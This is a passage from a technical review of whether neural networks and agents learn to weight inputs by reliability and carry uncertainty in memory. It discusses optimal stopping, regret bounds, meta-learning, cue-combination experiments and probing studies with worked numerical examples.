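Certainty equivalence can fail if an agent's actions affect the quality of its readings. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, studies a sensor whose noise variance is $1 + x^2$, so it gets worse with distance from the origin. In the worked example, the agent's predicted variance is 2 and it can stay at 0 or move to 2. If it stays, the noise variance is 1, the gain is 2/3, and the next reading provides about 0.55 nats of information about the state. If it moves, the noise variance is 5, the gain is 2/7, and the reading provides about 0.17 nats. With constant noise, both actions would be equally informative. Here the agent has to take account of where its sensor works well.

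An agent can also learn more by choosing a larger control input. In the model of Wang and colleagues, a reading equals an unknown parameter times the agent's control input, plus noise of variance 1. If the agent's belief about the parameter has variance 1, it learns nothing from an input of zero, while an input of 1 reduces the variance to 0.5 and an input of 3 reduces it to 0.1. The agent therefore has a reason to choose a larger input than it would from its current estimate alone, but only if the information lowers its expected future cost. Wang and colleagues show that when the expected future cost doesn't depend on the input, acting on the mean of the agent's belief is still best for that step.

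Uncertainty also matters when mistakes in one direction are penalised more heavily than mistakes in the other. Suppose the robot that stops in front of a wall loses 1 point for each centimetre it stops short, and 19 points for each centimetre it would have gone too far. It should aim for a point that leaves a 5% chance of hitting the wall. If its belief about the wall's position is Gaussian, that point is 1.645 standard deviations short of the estimated position. An error variance of 1 cm² gives a margin of 1.6 cm, and a variance of 4 cm² gives 3.3 cm. Two robots with the same estimate should therefore stop in different places if their sensors differ in quality.

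### When to stop gathering evidence

Reliability matters even more when the agent decides how much evidence to collect. Suppose a hidden label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each reading equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent can take as many readings as it likes before it names the label, but each one reduces its reward.

A reading $x$ changes the log-odds in favour of +1 by

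$$\frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2x}{\sigma^2}$$

The contributions add up, so if the running sum of the readings is $S$, the probability that the label is +1 is

$$P(+1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2S/\sigma^2}}$$

For a known $\sigma$, the number of readings behind the sum makes no difference. The noise level makes a large one:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Log-odds at a sum of 2 | Chance of being right now | Chance after one more reading |
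|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 76.5% |

Suppose the penalty for each reading is 2% of the penalty for a wrong answer, and the readings so far sum to 2. At noise 1, the chance of error is 1.8%, so even eliminating it would gain less than the penalty for another reading, and the agent should answer. At noise 2, another reading would reduce the chance of error by 3.4 percentage points, so the agent should continue. It would need a sum of 8 to be as sure as it would be at noise 1 with a sum of 2. An agent that always stops at the same sum will therefore answer too early at noise 2 or too late at noise 1.

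If the agent doesn't control when the readings end, its best answer no longer depends on $\sigma$. It should answer +1 whenever the sum is positive, at any noise level that stays constant during the trial. The expected reward for that answer still depends on the noise. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the expected reward at a sum of 2 is 0.98 at the lower noise level and 0.73 at the higher one. A network trained to predict action values, such as a deep Q-network, therefore has to track reliability to predict accurately, even though its choice of answer doesn't depend on it. A network trained only to adjust its action probabilities doesn't have to. A probe might therefore find different information in two agents that behave the same way on this task.

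The agent can infer a hidden $\sigma$ from how much the readings scatter. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$ are equally likely beforehand. Readings of 1.2 and 0.8 have the same sum as readings of 4.5 and −2.5. The first pair makes $\sigma = 1$ more likely, and the ideal agent is 92% sure of the label. The second pair practically rules out $\sigma = 1$, and the agent is only 73% sure. The agent must therefore remember more than the running sum. The sum, the sum of squares and the number of readings are enough, so it doesn't need to store an explicit estimate of $\sigma$, although any policy that acts optimally here behaves as though it had one.

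*Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* similarly reports that stopping at a fixed bound on accumulated evidence is optimal only when features such as the evidence's informativeness are stable and known in advance. But the best bound can also change for reasons other than reliability, so an experimenter who sees an agent change its bound still has to check whether noise was the cause. For example, *Time-varying decision boundaries* describes a calculation by Rapoport and Burkheimer in which the best bound falls because the agent is running out of permitted readings.

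Measuring accuracy alone can also be misleading, because an agent with a better sensor may answer sooner instead of more accurately. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2014), people judged their direction of motion by sight and balance, and chose when to respond. Their behaviour was clearly suboptimal by traditional measures, which ignore reaction times.

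### What low regret requires

Each of these examples concerns one task. Nayebi asks more generally what must be true of any agent that performs well, and reduces prediction to a series of bets. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow it. The agent uses its history to bet on whether the event will happen. The environment then runs the actions, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right.

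Let $p$ be the probability of the event and $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ the margin. The better bet succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability $w$, its chance of success falls by $2mw$. Nayebi defines regret as this loss divided by the best possible chance of success, unlike the absolute difference in reward that Luis and colleagues use:

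$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

At a margin of 0.25, the fraction is 2/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.1 can choose wrongly at most 15% of the time. At a margin of 0.01, even an agent that always chooses wrongly has a regret of only 0.04. Low regret is therefore strong evidence that an agent chooses correctly on clear-cut bets, but very weak evidence that it does so on near coin flips. The same is true of regret averaged over many histories and tests. If half of all bets have a margin of at least 0.25, an average regret of 0.1 limits wrong choices on those bets to 30%.

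The result on memory also applies to sensors. Two histories of the trolley's distance can end in the same reading and lead to the same prediction of 40 cm for the next one, even though the sensor is clean in one history and dusty in the other. With the settled filters, the next reading has a standard deviation of 2 cm around the prediction if the sensor is clean and 5 cm if it is dusty. The probability that it falls between 38 and 42 cm is therefore 68% with the clean sensor and 31% with the dusty one, which changes the correct bet. A robot whose memory is identical after both histories must bet the same way after both. If the two histories are equally common, its average regret is at least 26%, however it mixes its bets.

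Nayebi proves the general version for environments with finitely many states and observations. If a policy's memory merges histories that call for opposite bets with a margin of at least $\gamma$, the policy's regret is at least the proportion of such cases times $2\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$. A policy with low regret therefore cannot have such a memory. A corollary applies this to regimes, which are hidden conditions that change what the agent should do. If a change of regime reverses a clear-cut bet, a low-regret policy's memory must distinguish the two regimes. A sensor becoming dusty would be such a change if the task includes bets like the one above.

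This shows that the memory must distinguish some clean histories from some dusty ones, which is less than an estimate of reliability. Nayebi also proves that even-odds bets cannot, in general, reveal how probable an event is, because an agent that is 73% sure of a label and one that is 98% sure make the same bet. The solution is to offer the agent a choice between its bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With a lottery that wins 85% of the time, the agent with the good sensor should back its own answer and the agent with the poor one should take the lottery. If an experimenter offers $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and the average regret is $\bar\delta$, the average of the agent's choices recovers the probability with a mean squared error of at most

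$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.0225, or a typical error of up to 0.15. Real tasks sometimes include similar choices, such as whether to give up some reward for another reading or switch to a safe fallback. These options are worthwhile only below a certain level of confidence, so a task with many of them gives the agent a reason to represent reliability in finer detail.

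Nayebi notes that, under the theorems, an agent need not make distinctions that its tasks never test. It can also ignore a rarely tested distinction with little regret. If the sensor is dusty on one day in a hundred, a robot that always bets on a clean sensor has an average regret of about 0.5% on the bet described above. The theorems also assume an agent that already has low regret, and don't show that training will produce one.

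### Ambiguous states and clear decisions

An agent can be unsure of its state and still know what to do. If the robot is two metres from the wall, it should drive forward whether its sensor is clean or dusty. In *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) compare the best decision an agent can make from its observations with the best it could make if it knew the full state. They show that ambiguity causes no loss exactly when a single action is optimal in practically every state that fits the observations.

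For two actions, let $\delta$ now stand for the cost of the first minus the cost of the second in a given state. The unavoidable loss after a history $h$ is

$$D(h) = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[\,|\delta|\,] - |\mathbb{E}[\delta]|\big)$$

where the averages are over the states that fit the history. Suppose there are two such states, equally likely, with cost differences of 4 and 2. The second action is better in both, and the loss is ½(3 − 3) = 0. If the differences are 4 and −2, the second action is still the better choice on average, but it is wrong in one state, and the loss is ½(3 − 1) = 1.

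Meng and colleagues simulated a system with a hidden orientation, where the agent chooses between two programs of action to reach a goal in the plane. They designed the 38,400 combinations of history and goal so that half left the orientation ambiguous. The two possible orientations required different actions in only 13.49% of all combinations, or 26.98% of the ambiguous ones. These proportions depend on the system and the choice of goals, but they show that counting ambiguous states can greatly overstate how much the missing information matters.

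The agent could also choose the best action for every goal without reconstructing the orientation, using only three numbers computed from the history. But the mean outcome of each action was not always enough. Suppose one action always ends at 0 and the other ends at +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, but for a target at 0, the first has an expected squared error of 0 and the second has one of 1. This difficulty doesn't arise in the linear-quadratic problem, because the agent's actions don't change the spread of the outcomes. In the simulation, an agent that used only the means differed from the optimal choice in 0.61% of combinations, so it could have gained from representing uncertainty, but very little on this task.

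### Training with memory over many noise levels

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that when a task rewards the Bayesian calculation, ordinary training is enough for a network to learn it, provided the network has memory and trains on many related tasks. At the start of each episode, the training program resets the memory and randomly draws a hidden parameter $\theta$, which in the trolley example would be the sensor variance $r$. The network receives the readings but never $\theta$, and the training algorithm reduces the network's average loss over all episodes.

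The data then provide the Bayesian weighting. Let clean and dusty sensors be equally common in training, and consider all the moments at which a settled filter would predict 40 cm but the reading is 46 cm. About 95% of them come from dusty episodes, because a clean sensor rarely produces such a reading. The network cannot tell the episodes apart, so the response that minimizes its average loss has to suit this 95-to-5 mixture. For squared error the best response is to raise the estimate by 1.3 cm, exactly as the ideal agent would. For predictions of the next observation, Ortega and colleagues show that the best possible output is

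$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

This is the average of the predictions under each $\theta$, weighted by the probability of that $\theta$ given the observations so far. A network can produce it without explicitly applying Bayes' rule, but its memory must retain whatever the formula needs from the past. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases, its memory states formed a pattern that closely resembled a table of the numbers of heads and tails so far.

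*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that the argument extends to decisions, where the optimal policy also balances exploration against earning reward. Ortega and colleagues explain that this is harder to learn because nobody has the optimal actions to use as training examples, so the policy must improve while generating its own data. They also argue that something similar can happen without a designer planning it. If an agent with limited memory learns from one long stream of data, its memory will return to the same state many times, and the stretches in between act as separate tasks. An agent trained for months with a sometimes dusty sensor might therefore learn to infer dust even if nobody divided its training into episodes.

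The argument is convincing as a description of the best possible network, but applying it to a real one requires several assumptions, including that the network has enough memory. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) defines the unavoidable loss for a controller with $B$ bits of memory, which is zero if $2^B$ memory states are enough for optimal control. How the controller uses those bits also matters, since in one of the paper's examples a summary updated at each step is optimal while a window of recent observations with the same budget is not. It is hard to check whether a neural network has enough memory. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour on 14 small tasks, but noted that nobody knew how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely.

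Training must also find the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The earlier examples suggest where this assumption might fail. With one sensor that is clean on half of all days, the best fixed gain has an average error of 2.85, and a filter given the noise level has an error of 2.5. A network that first learns the fixed gain can therefore reduce its error by at most 0.35, and by less if it has to infer the noise level. When two sensors swap quality, the best fixed weighting has an error of 2.5, and the ideal error is 0.9. The optimum tracks reliability in both cases, but learning to track it can reduce the error much more in the second.

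Finally, the noise after training has to come from the same mix as the noise in training, because that mix becomes the network's prior. If $r$ was 2 or 20 in training, the argument doesn't determine what the network will do when $r$ is 200. Ortega and colleagues say that its behavior then depends on how well it generalizes, and that the same is true of episodes longer than those in training.

The mix of training tasks also determines how much rare failures count. If one day in a hundred is dusty, training on average loss gives dusty days only a hundredth of the weight, even if a mistake on such a day would be disastrous in use. Ortega and colleagues suggest changing the mix to produce more cautious strategies. The robot, for example, could be trained on more dusty days than it will meet in use. But its prior would then overstate the chance of dust, so it would sometimes distrust a clean sensor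 after an ordinary bad reading.

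## Can a network trained only on correct answers learn to weight inputs by reliability?

The argument from theory describes the best possible network, but ordinary training may not find it. In 2016, Orhan and Ma tested whether it does, and the final version of their paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2017. Neuroscientists had already built networks that combined noisy signals almost optimally, but they had designed the connections by hand or trained the networks on the correct probabilities. Orhan and Ma instead trained small, standard networks with only the right answer as feedback.

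### Inputs that show their own reliability

Each input in their main experiments was a population of simulated neurons, usually 50. In most tasks, a neuron responds most strongly to one preferred value of the stimulus, such as a position, and less to values further away. On each trial it fires a random number of spikes drawn from a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A gain that changes from trial to trial multiplies every neuron's mean spike count. A neuron with a mean count of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, half the mean. Quadrupling the gain raises the mean to 16 and the standard deviation to 4, a quarter of the mean. A higher gain therefore makes the input more reliable.

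In the cue combination task, two populations respond to the same stimulus, each with its own gain. If every stimulus value is equally likely, the optimal estimate is approximately

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_i \phi_i\,(r_{1,i} + r_{2,i})}{\sum_i (r_{1,i} + r_{2,i})}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the preferred value of neuron $i$ and $r_{1,i}$ and $r_{2,i}$ are the spike counts of the matching neurons in the two populations. In effect, each spike is one vote for its neuron's preferred value, and the estimate is the average vote. Suppose the first population fires 30 spikes that average 40 cm and the second fires 10 that average 44 cm. The estimate is 41 cm, which gives the first population a weight of 0.75. This is the same as inverse-variance weighting, because the reliability of each population's estimate is proportional to its number of spikes.

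The strength of the current input indicated its reliability, so the network didn't have to infer a hidden noise level or remember earlier inputs. But it had to learn to use this cue without explicit feedback about reliability. The network had one layer of 200 hidden units. Each unit multiplied the spike counts by its connection strengths, added up the results and a constant called a bias, and output zero if the total was negative. A single output unit combined the hidden units' outputs into an estimate, and training reduced the squared error between this estimate and the true stimulus.

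### Performance on seven tasks

Orhan and Ma trained networks on seven main tasks. For tasks with a numerical answer, they measured the fractional error, the percentage by which a network's root mean squared error exceeded that of the optimal estimate. They also tested reference models that estimated each cue optimally but averaged the estimates with equal weights. These models did much worse than the trained networks. With enough hidden units, the trained networks got within 10% of optimal performance on six tasks and within 15% on the seventh, a visual search among distractors.

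One of the tasks, coordinate transformation, provides no evidence of reliability weighting. The network adds an object's position relative to the eye to the eye's position, and the best way to do this doesn't depend on which input is noisier.

Binary categorization is more informative. The network receives a noisy measurement of an orientation and has to classify it into one of two categories, which have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3. If the measurement is exact, the network should choose the wide category when the orientation is more than 1.6 from the mean. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2, this boundary moves out to 2.8, because noise often pushes measurements from the narrow category further from the mean. A network with a fixed boundary would make avoidable mistakes at one noise level or the other.

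On this task, Orhan and Ma also trained networks on the same sequence of trials that a monkey had received in an earlier experiment. They fitted the learning rate to the monkey's learning curve, and the networks' decisions then developed as the monkey's had. For both the monkey and the networks, a rule in which the boundary is a quadratic function of the noise fitted best at first, and a linear rule fitted better later. Neither rule is optimal, so training can produce a rough dependence on reliability before it produces the right one. People learned faster than the networks, perhaps because the experimenters had described the task to them.

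The Kalman filtering task needed a recurrent network, which has a memory, because the stimulus drifted over 25 time steps. The network had to weigh each new input against its earlier estimate. The gain changed at every step, but it was visible in the spikes, as in the other tasks, so the network did not have to infer how noisy the input was.

### Unequal cues after equal training

A network trained on every combination of gains might have learned a separate response for each. Orhan and Ma therefore trained a cue combination network on only 50 examples, in which the two gains were both 5 or both 25. They tested it on all 25 pairs of gains from 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and its fractional error was 10.9%.

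That figure doesn't show whether the network weighted the cues by reliability. If noise variance is inversely proportional to gain, a model that estimates each cue perfectly but always weights the two equally would have an error about 9% above the optimum over the same 25 pairs. Many of the pairs are equal or nearly so, so equal weights add little error on average. The network also had to learn to read each population from 50 examples, which probably explains part of its error.

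The cue-conflict test shows that the network weights cues by reliability. Orhan and Ma gave the two input populations slightly different stimuli, which had never happened in training, and calculated the weight on each cue from the network's answer. Under the optimal rule, the weight on the first cue should rise from about 0.17 when its gain is a fifth of the other's to 0.83 when it is five times the other's. The network's weights followed this change, even though equal weights had always been best for the gains used in training.

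Orhan and Ma explain this success partly by a symmetry of the task. Multiplying both gains by the same number doesn't change the optimal rule, so a network that has learned the rule at one overall strength has less to learn at another. They attribute the rest to the network's inductive biases, which are the ways its design inclines it to behave outside the training conditions.

The formula uses only the sum of the two populations' spikes, and a trial with gains of 5 and 25 produces on average the same sum as one with gains of 15 and 15. If training leads the network to treat matching neurons in the two populations alike, an unequal pair resembles an equal pair with a gain between those of the two equal pairs used in training. Even in training, one population sometimes fires more than the other by chance, and the optimal rule then gives it more weight. The network could follow the changing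 reliabilities just by counting every spike equally. This is still a form of reliability weighting, but other kinds of input may not have such a simple solution.

### The transplant test

The training target was a single number, and the best answer under squared error is the mean of the belief. A network could output the mean and discard the belief's width, which measures its uncertainty. To find out whether the hidden layer kept the width, Orhan and Ma copied the layer into a larger network with a third input population. They froze the copied layer and trained the rest of the network to combine all three cues.

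The best answer in this task depends on the width of the belief from the first two cues. Suppose those cues together suggest 40 cm, and the third suggests 44 cm with a variance of 1. If the belief from the first two also has a variance of 1, the best answer is 42 cm, but if its variance is 3, the best answer is 43 cm. The new part of the network combined the three cues almost optimally, even though it received the first two only through the frozen layer. The test also worked with a layer trained on coordinate transformation. Orhan and Ma concluded that the hidden layers had largely preserved the width even though the original tasks didn't require it.

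Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, dispute what this shows. They point out that a "copycat" layer, which passes on its inputs unchanged, would also succeed, because the new part of the network could compute the width from the original spikes. In their view, a layer represents a belief only if it keeps what the belief requires and discards the rest. For example, 30 spikes that average 40 cm and 10 that average 44 cm lead to the same belief as two sets of 20 spikes that both average 41 cm. If a layer held only the belief, nobody could tell from it which of these inputs had occurred.

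Kalburge and Lengyel retrained networks on cue combination and coordinate transformation, then used probes to try to recover both the correct belief and the original inputs from the hidden layer. The probes recovered the belief reasonably well, but they also recovered the inputs about as well as they did from the copycat. Kalburge and Lengyel also looked for a less strict form of representation, in which a simple linear probe can read the belief even though the layer holds other information. In cue combination, this is trivially easy even for the copycat. In coordinate transformation, the linear probe did worse than a more powerful one, and training did not narrow the gap. They found no compact belief in recurrent networks trained on Kalman filtering either.

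The objection is a convincing criticism of the transplant test. Orhan and Ma themselves thought the preserved width was probably a generic property, since even a small number of random combinations of the inputs can retain most of their information. But the objection doesn't show that the networks failed to use reliability, and the retrained networks still gave accurate estimates. They had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, and their training didn't penalise them for keeping unnecessary detail. A network can weight its inputs correctly without forming a separate estimate of its uncertainty.

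A network can also keep the information without being able to use it. When Orhan and Ma set the connections into the hidden layer at random and trained only the output, the fractional error on cue combination was over 100%. Full training had therefore changed the hidden layer in a way that made good weighting possible.

In a more worrying result, Kalburge and Lengyel trained cue combination networks on low gains only and tested them on higher ones. Early in training, the probes could recover the belief well from the hidden layer, but by the end, that layer was no more informative than a model that had the correct mean and the same width on every trial. Longer training had removed information about uncertainty that the task didn't require.

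### Uncertainty in sparse activity

Orhan and Ma also found that, in tasks where the correct answer doesn't depend on the overall gain, higher gain (more reliable input) made the hidden layer's activity sparser. Fewer units were active, but those units responded more strongly.

This happens because most of the connections into the hidden layer become negative while the biases become positive. For example, four units with a bias of 2 might receive summed inputs of −2, −1.5, −1 and 1.5 at a gain of 1. After adding the bias, their activities are 0, 0.5, 1 and 3.5. Doubling the gain doubles the inputs but leaves the bias unchanged, so the first three units are now at zero and the fourth rises to 5. The total activity is 5 in both cases, so an output that depends on the total stays the same. But the number of active units falls from three to one, which shows that the gain has changed.

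In a network trained on coordinate transformation, the sparseness of the hidden layer had a correlation of 0.81 with the gain, or strength, of the input, while average hidden activity had almost none. In causal inference, where the network decides whether two signals have the same source, the evidence for the decision grows with the gain, and average activity, rather than sparseness, rose with the gain. The code also depended on how the network produced its output. When Orhan and Ma divided the output by the total hidden activity, average activity varied with reliability even in tasks that had previously produced the sparse code.

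These correlations could mean that the layer represents uncertainty, or only that it responds to strong input. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test similar to Walker and colleagues' criterion of specificity. Under this test, a dim image and a bright but noisy one should have the same effect if they leave the agent equally unsure. The sparse code has not passed such a test, because Orhan and Ma analysed it only where reliability simply multiplied the input.

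Some experiments tested whether networks could perform well with other forms of reliability. In one, lower reliability flattened the pattern of activity across the population but left its average strength unchanged, so the network could not judge reliability by counting spikes. In another, contrast changed both the strength of the response and the stimulus value that each neuron preferred. The networks were close to optimal in both, which answers the objection that they could use only the strength of the input. But reliability could still be inferred from the input on every trial, and it took the same form in training and testing, so the experiments don't show that a network trained on one sign of poor quality can recognize another.

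### Training on reward

Correct answers are much more informative than rewards. An agent that receives the true position after each attempt can see how far off it was and in which direction, while an agent that receives a reward learns only how good its chosen action was. Weisswange, Rothkopf and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning*, had already trained a small network with rewards. It received noisy visual and auditory positions and chose where to turn. The reward was highest at the true position and fell with distance. After 100,000 training steps, the network's errors closely matched those of the optimal Bayesian observer.

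In a conflict test with the sound at position 12 and the visual signal at 18, the network's judgements moved towards the visual signal as visual noise decreased, much as people's do. But Weisswange and colleagues trained the network separately for each level of visual noise, so a fixed weighting for each level would have been enough to produce this result. In another experiment, they changed the visual noise during training and the network's performance soon recovered, which shows that it could relearn its weights quickly because the training algorithm was still adjusting its connections.

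Their best evidence comes from a simulation of the eye in which vision was accurate in the centre and noisier towards the edges. The trained network relied mostly on vision for central positions, mostly on sound for outer ones, and on a mixture of the two in between. It could use the apparent position as a cue to how reliable vision was, and it had learned from reward alone to change its weighting with the current input.

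The network also learned when not to combine the signals. In a harder version of the task, the sight and the sound sometimes came from different objects, and turning to either one earned reward. The network earned 46.6% of the maximum reward, compared with 47.9% for the best Bayesian observer, 41.6% for one that never combined the signals and 37.9% for one that always did.

*Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) also reported near-optimal combination after training on reward. The networks judged whether flashes, clicks or both came faster than 12.5 times a second. One network had discrimination thresholds (lower is better) of 2.12 for flashes, 2.10 for clicks and 1.45 for both. Optimal weighting would give 1.49 for both, but so would equal weighting, because the two senses were almost equally reliable. The same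 is true of the other five networks tested, so the experiment confirms that a network can learn from reward to combine two inputs but provides little evidence of how it weights them.

Another of their tasks tested whether a network could act on its own uncertainty. The network had to judge which of two signals was stronger, but on half the trials it could instead accept a guaranteed reward worth 70% of the reward for a correct answer. This choice is similar to the lotteries in Nayebi's theorems, and an ideal agent should accept whenever its chance of being right is below 70%. The network accepted more often when the evidence was weak or brief. When it declined, it was also more accurate than on trials of similar difficulty with no offer. It had therefore learned to use information about its chance of being right on each trial. However, the task varied the strength and duration of the evidence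 rather than the quality of a sensor.

Designers can also build uncertainty into reward-based training. In *Reward Maximization Justifies the Transition from Sensory Selection at Childhood*, Daee, Mirian and Ahmadabadi (2014) built a learner that chooses between senses using confidence intervals on the reward it expects from each. The learner makes no prior assumptions about the sensors, but the researchers supplied the test for choosing the most informative one, so their work cannot show that training produces such a test.

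Results from one trained network may also not hold for another. In *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks on a version of the flash-and-click task. The training procedure was the same for every network, but the random starting connections differed. On average the networks were faster and more accurate with two senses than with one, but they varied widely in accuracy, speed and bias. In their review *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, Ghosh and Butler (2026) recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour appears and under what conditions, not only that a network showed it. Orhan and Ma averaged their main results over ten training runs, but the results of their conflict test, the most direct evidence that a network had learned to follow reliability, come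 from a single network.

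## Does an agent's memory hold a belief or only a best guess?

Orhan and Ma's networks could estimate how reliable an input was from the input itself. An agent that gathers evidence over time must also carry its uncertainty in memory from one observation to the next. Suppose it predicts tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. It should give heads a probability of 50% after one head and one tail, and also after nine of each. But if the next toss is a head, the first estimate should rise to 60% and the second only to 52%. A memory that held only the best guess of 50% could not produce both responses.

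### Bits of belief in a maze

In 2022, Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict the value of each action (the discounted total of future rewards) from past observations and actions. The agent took the action with the highest predicted value, and nothing in its training referred to beliefs. The researchers tried five designs of recurrent cell, the component that updates a network's memory at each step, and averaged their results over four training runs.

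The simplest task, the T-Maze, is a corridor that ends in a junction. The treasure is either up or down from the junction, and the first observation shows which. After that, the agent sees only whether it is in the corridor or at the junction. It earns 4 points for finding the treasure and loses 0.1 for bumping into a wall. A 50-step maze has 51 positions in each of two layouts, which makes 102 possible states.

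Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much of the correct belief the memory contained using the mutual information between the two, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This measure captures both linear and nonlinear relationships. If the agent visits all 102 states equally often, a memory that fully identifies the state shares log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits with the belief. A memory that tracks the position but not the layout shares 5.67 bits, and one that has only the layout shares 1 bit. The best networks reached an estimated 6.5 bits. In a 100-step maze, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

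The agent needs much less than this to act well. It can go right until it sees the junction and then turn the way the first observation indicated, which takes 1 bit of memory. Yet no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return, probably because the networks were trained to predict values. Under the best policy, the value is 4 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 1.5 points, at the start of the corridor and 4 points at the junction, so a network has to keep track of its position to predict values accurately. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting values generally takes more information than choosing actions. They expected similar results from agents trained directly on their choice of actions, but left testing this for later work.

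However, every move in this maze succeeds and the first observation is always correct, so an ideal agent is always certain of its state, and its belief is the same as its best guess. The 6.5 bits therefore don't show whether the agent's memory represents uncertainty.

Other tasks in the paper do involve uncertainty. In one version of the maze, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time and can lose track of its position because the corridor looks the same everywhere. In Mountain Hike, the agent walks towards a summit and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing. Computing the exact belief is intractable in both versions of Mountain Hike, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a particle filter and measured how much information the agent's memory shared with the particles.

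In all of the tasks, mutual information rose during training, and networks with more of it tended to earn more:

| Task | Linear correlation with return | Range across the five cells | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze with random moves | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.74 | 0.30 |
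| Mountain Hike, hidden direction | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.67 | 0.62 |

The correlation is strongest in the task with no uncertainty. Return and mutual information both increase during training, so they would be somewhat correlated even if neither affected the other.

It is also hard to say how complete the beliefs were in the uncertain tasks. In the maze with random moves, the best policies' memory held at least 4.5 bits of information about the belief, but the maximum is unknown, so the memory might have held the whole belief or mostly its peak. The estimates are also lower bounds. The method trains a second network to tell real pairs of memory state and belief from shuffled pairs, and the better that network does, the higher the estimate. A high estimate therefore shows that the information is present, but an estimate may be low only because the second network failed to find it.

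Adding distractions gave the most convincing evidence that training shaped the memory. Lambrechts and colleagues gave the agent noisy observations of one or four extra variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. During training, the memory came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. A network that recorded everything would not have shown this pattern. The filtering was incomplete, because with four extra variables in the maze the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant state.

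They also checked whether the memory followed the belief only along the agent's usual routes. When they generated histories with partly or completely random actions, mutual information still increased over training, but it was lower when the actions were more random. This test varied the agent's actions and left the observation noise unchanged, so it doesn't show what would happen with a worse sensor.

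### Can the memory stand in for the Bayesian agent's?

Two years earlier, Mikulik and colleagues had used a stricter test. They chose 14 tasks for which they could compute the ideal agent exactly. In ten, a network predicts the next observation. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payoffs. A random draw at the start of each 20-step episode set the hidden coin bias or payoffs.

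They first compared behaviour. For the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the Bayesian agent the same observations and measured how far apart their predicted distributions were. For the bandits, they compared expected reward, since several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal Bayesian agent on both measures.

Mikulik and colleagues next tested whether the recurrent network and the Bayesian agent could simulate each other. They trained a small network to translate the recurrent network's memory into the Bayesian agent's internal state, which for the coin task is a count of heads and a count of tails. They then checked whether the translation was accurate and whether the Bayesian agent, starting from the translated state, gave the same output as the recurrent network. The two outputs matched closely on nearly every task.

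The reverse translation worked less well. When they converted the Bayesian state into a memory state and placed it in the recurrent network, the network's output often differed from the Bayesian agent's. They suspect that the memory keeps unnecessary detail. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the Bayesian agent ends in the same state after both, but the recurrent network may not. If its memory records the order, that order can't be recovered from the counts alone. The method may also be partly responsible, because it set only two to four summary dimensions of a memory with 64 or 512 numbers and left the rest at their averages.

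Translating an agent's memory into Bayesian states, the direction that succeeded, does not by itself show that the memory holds a belief. In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could translate the memories of untrained networks about as accurately as those of trained ones. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect": a large recurrent network with random connections tends to reach a different memory state after every history, so its memory effectively records that history. A powerful enough translator can then compute the belief from this record, as with Kalburge and Lengyel's copycat layer. The untrained networks failed the test only because their outputs were wrong.

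The tasks limit what the result shows about uncertainty. In the coin task, the agent sees one toss per step, so a best guess and a step counter are all the network needs. The bandit tasks require more, because the agent's choices determine how much evidence it has about each lever. The ideal policy depends on whether the agent has, for example, pulled the left lever fifteen times and the right one only twice, but a step counter records only the total number of pulls.

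### Reward alone often leaves the belief incomplete

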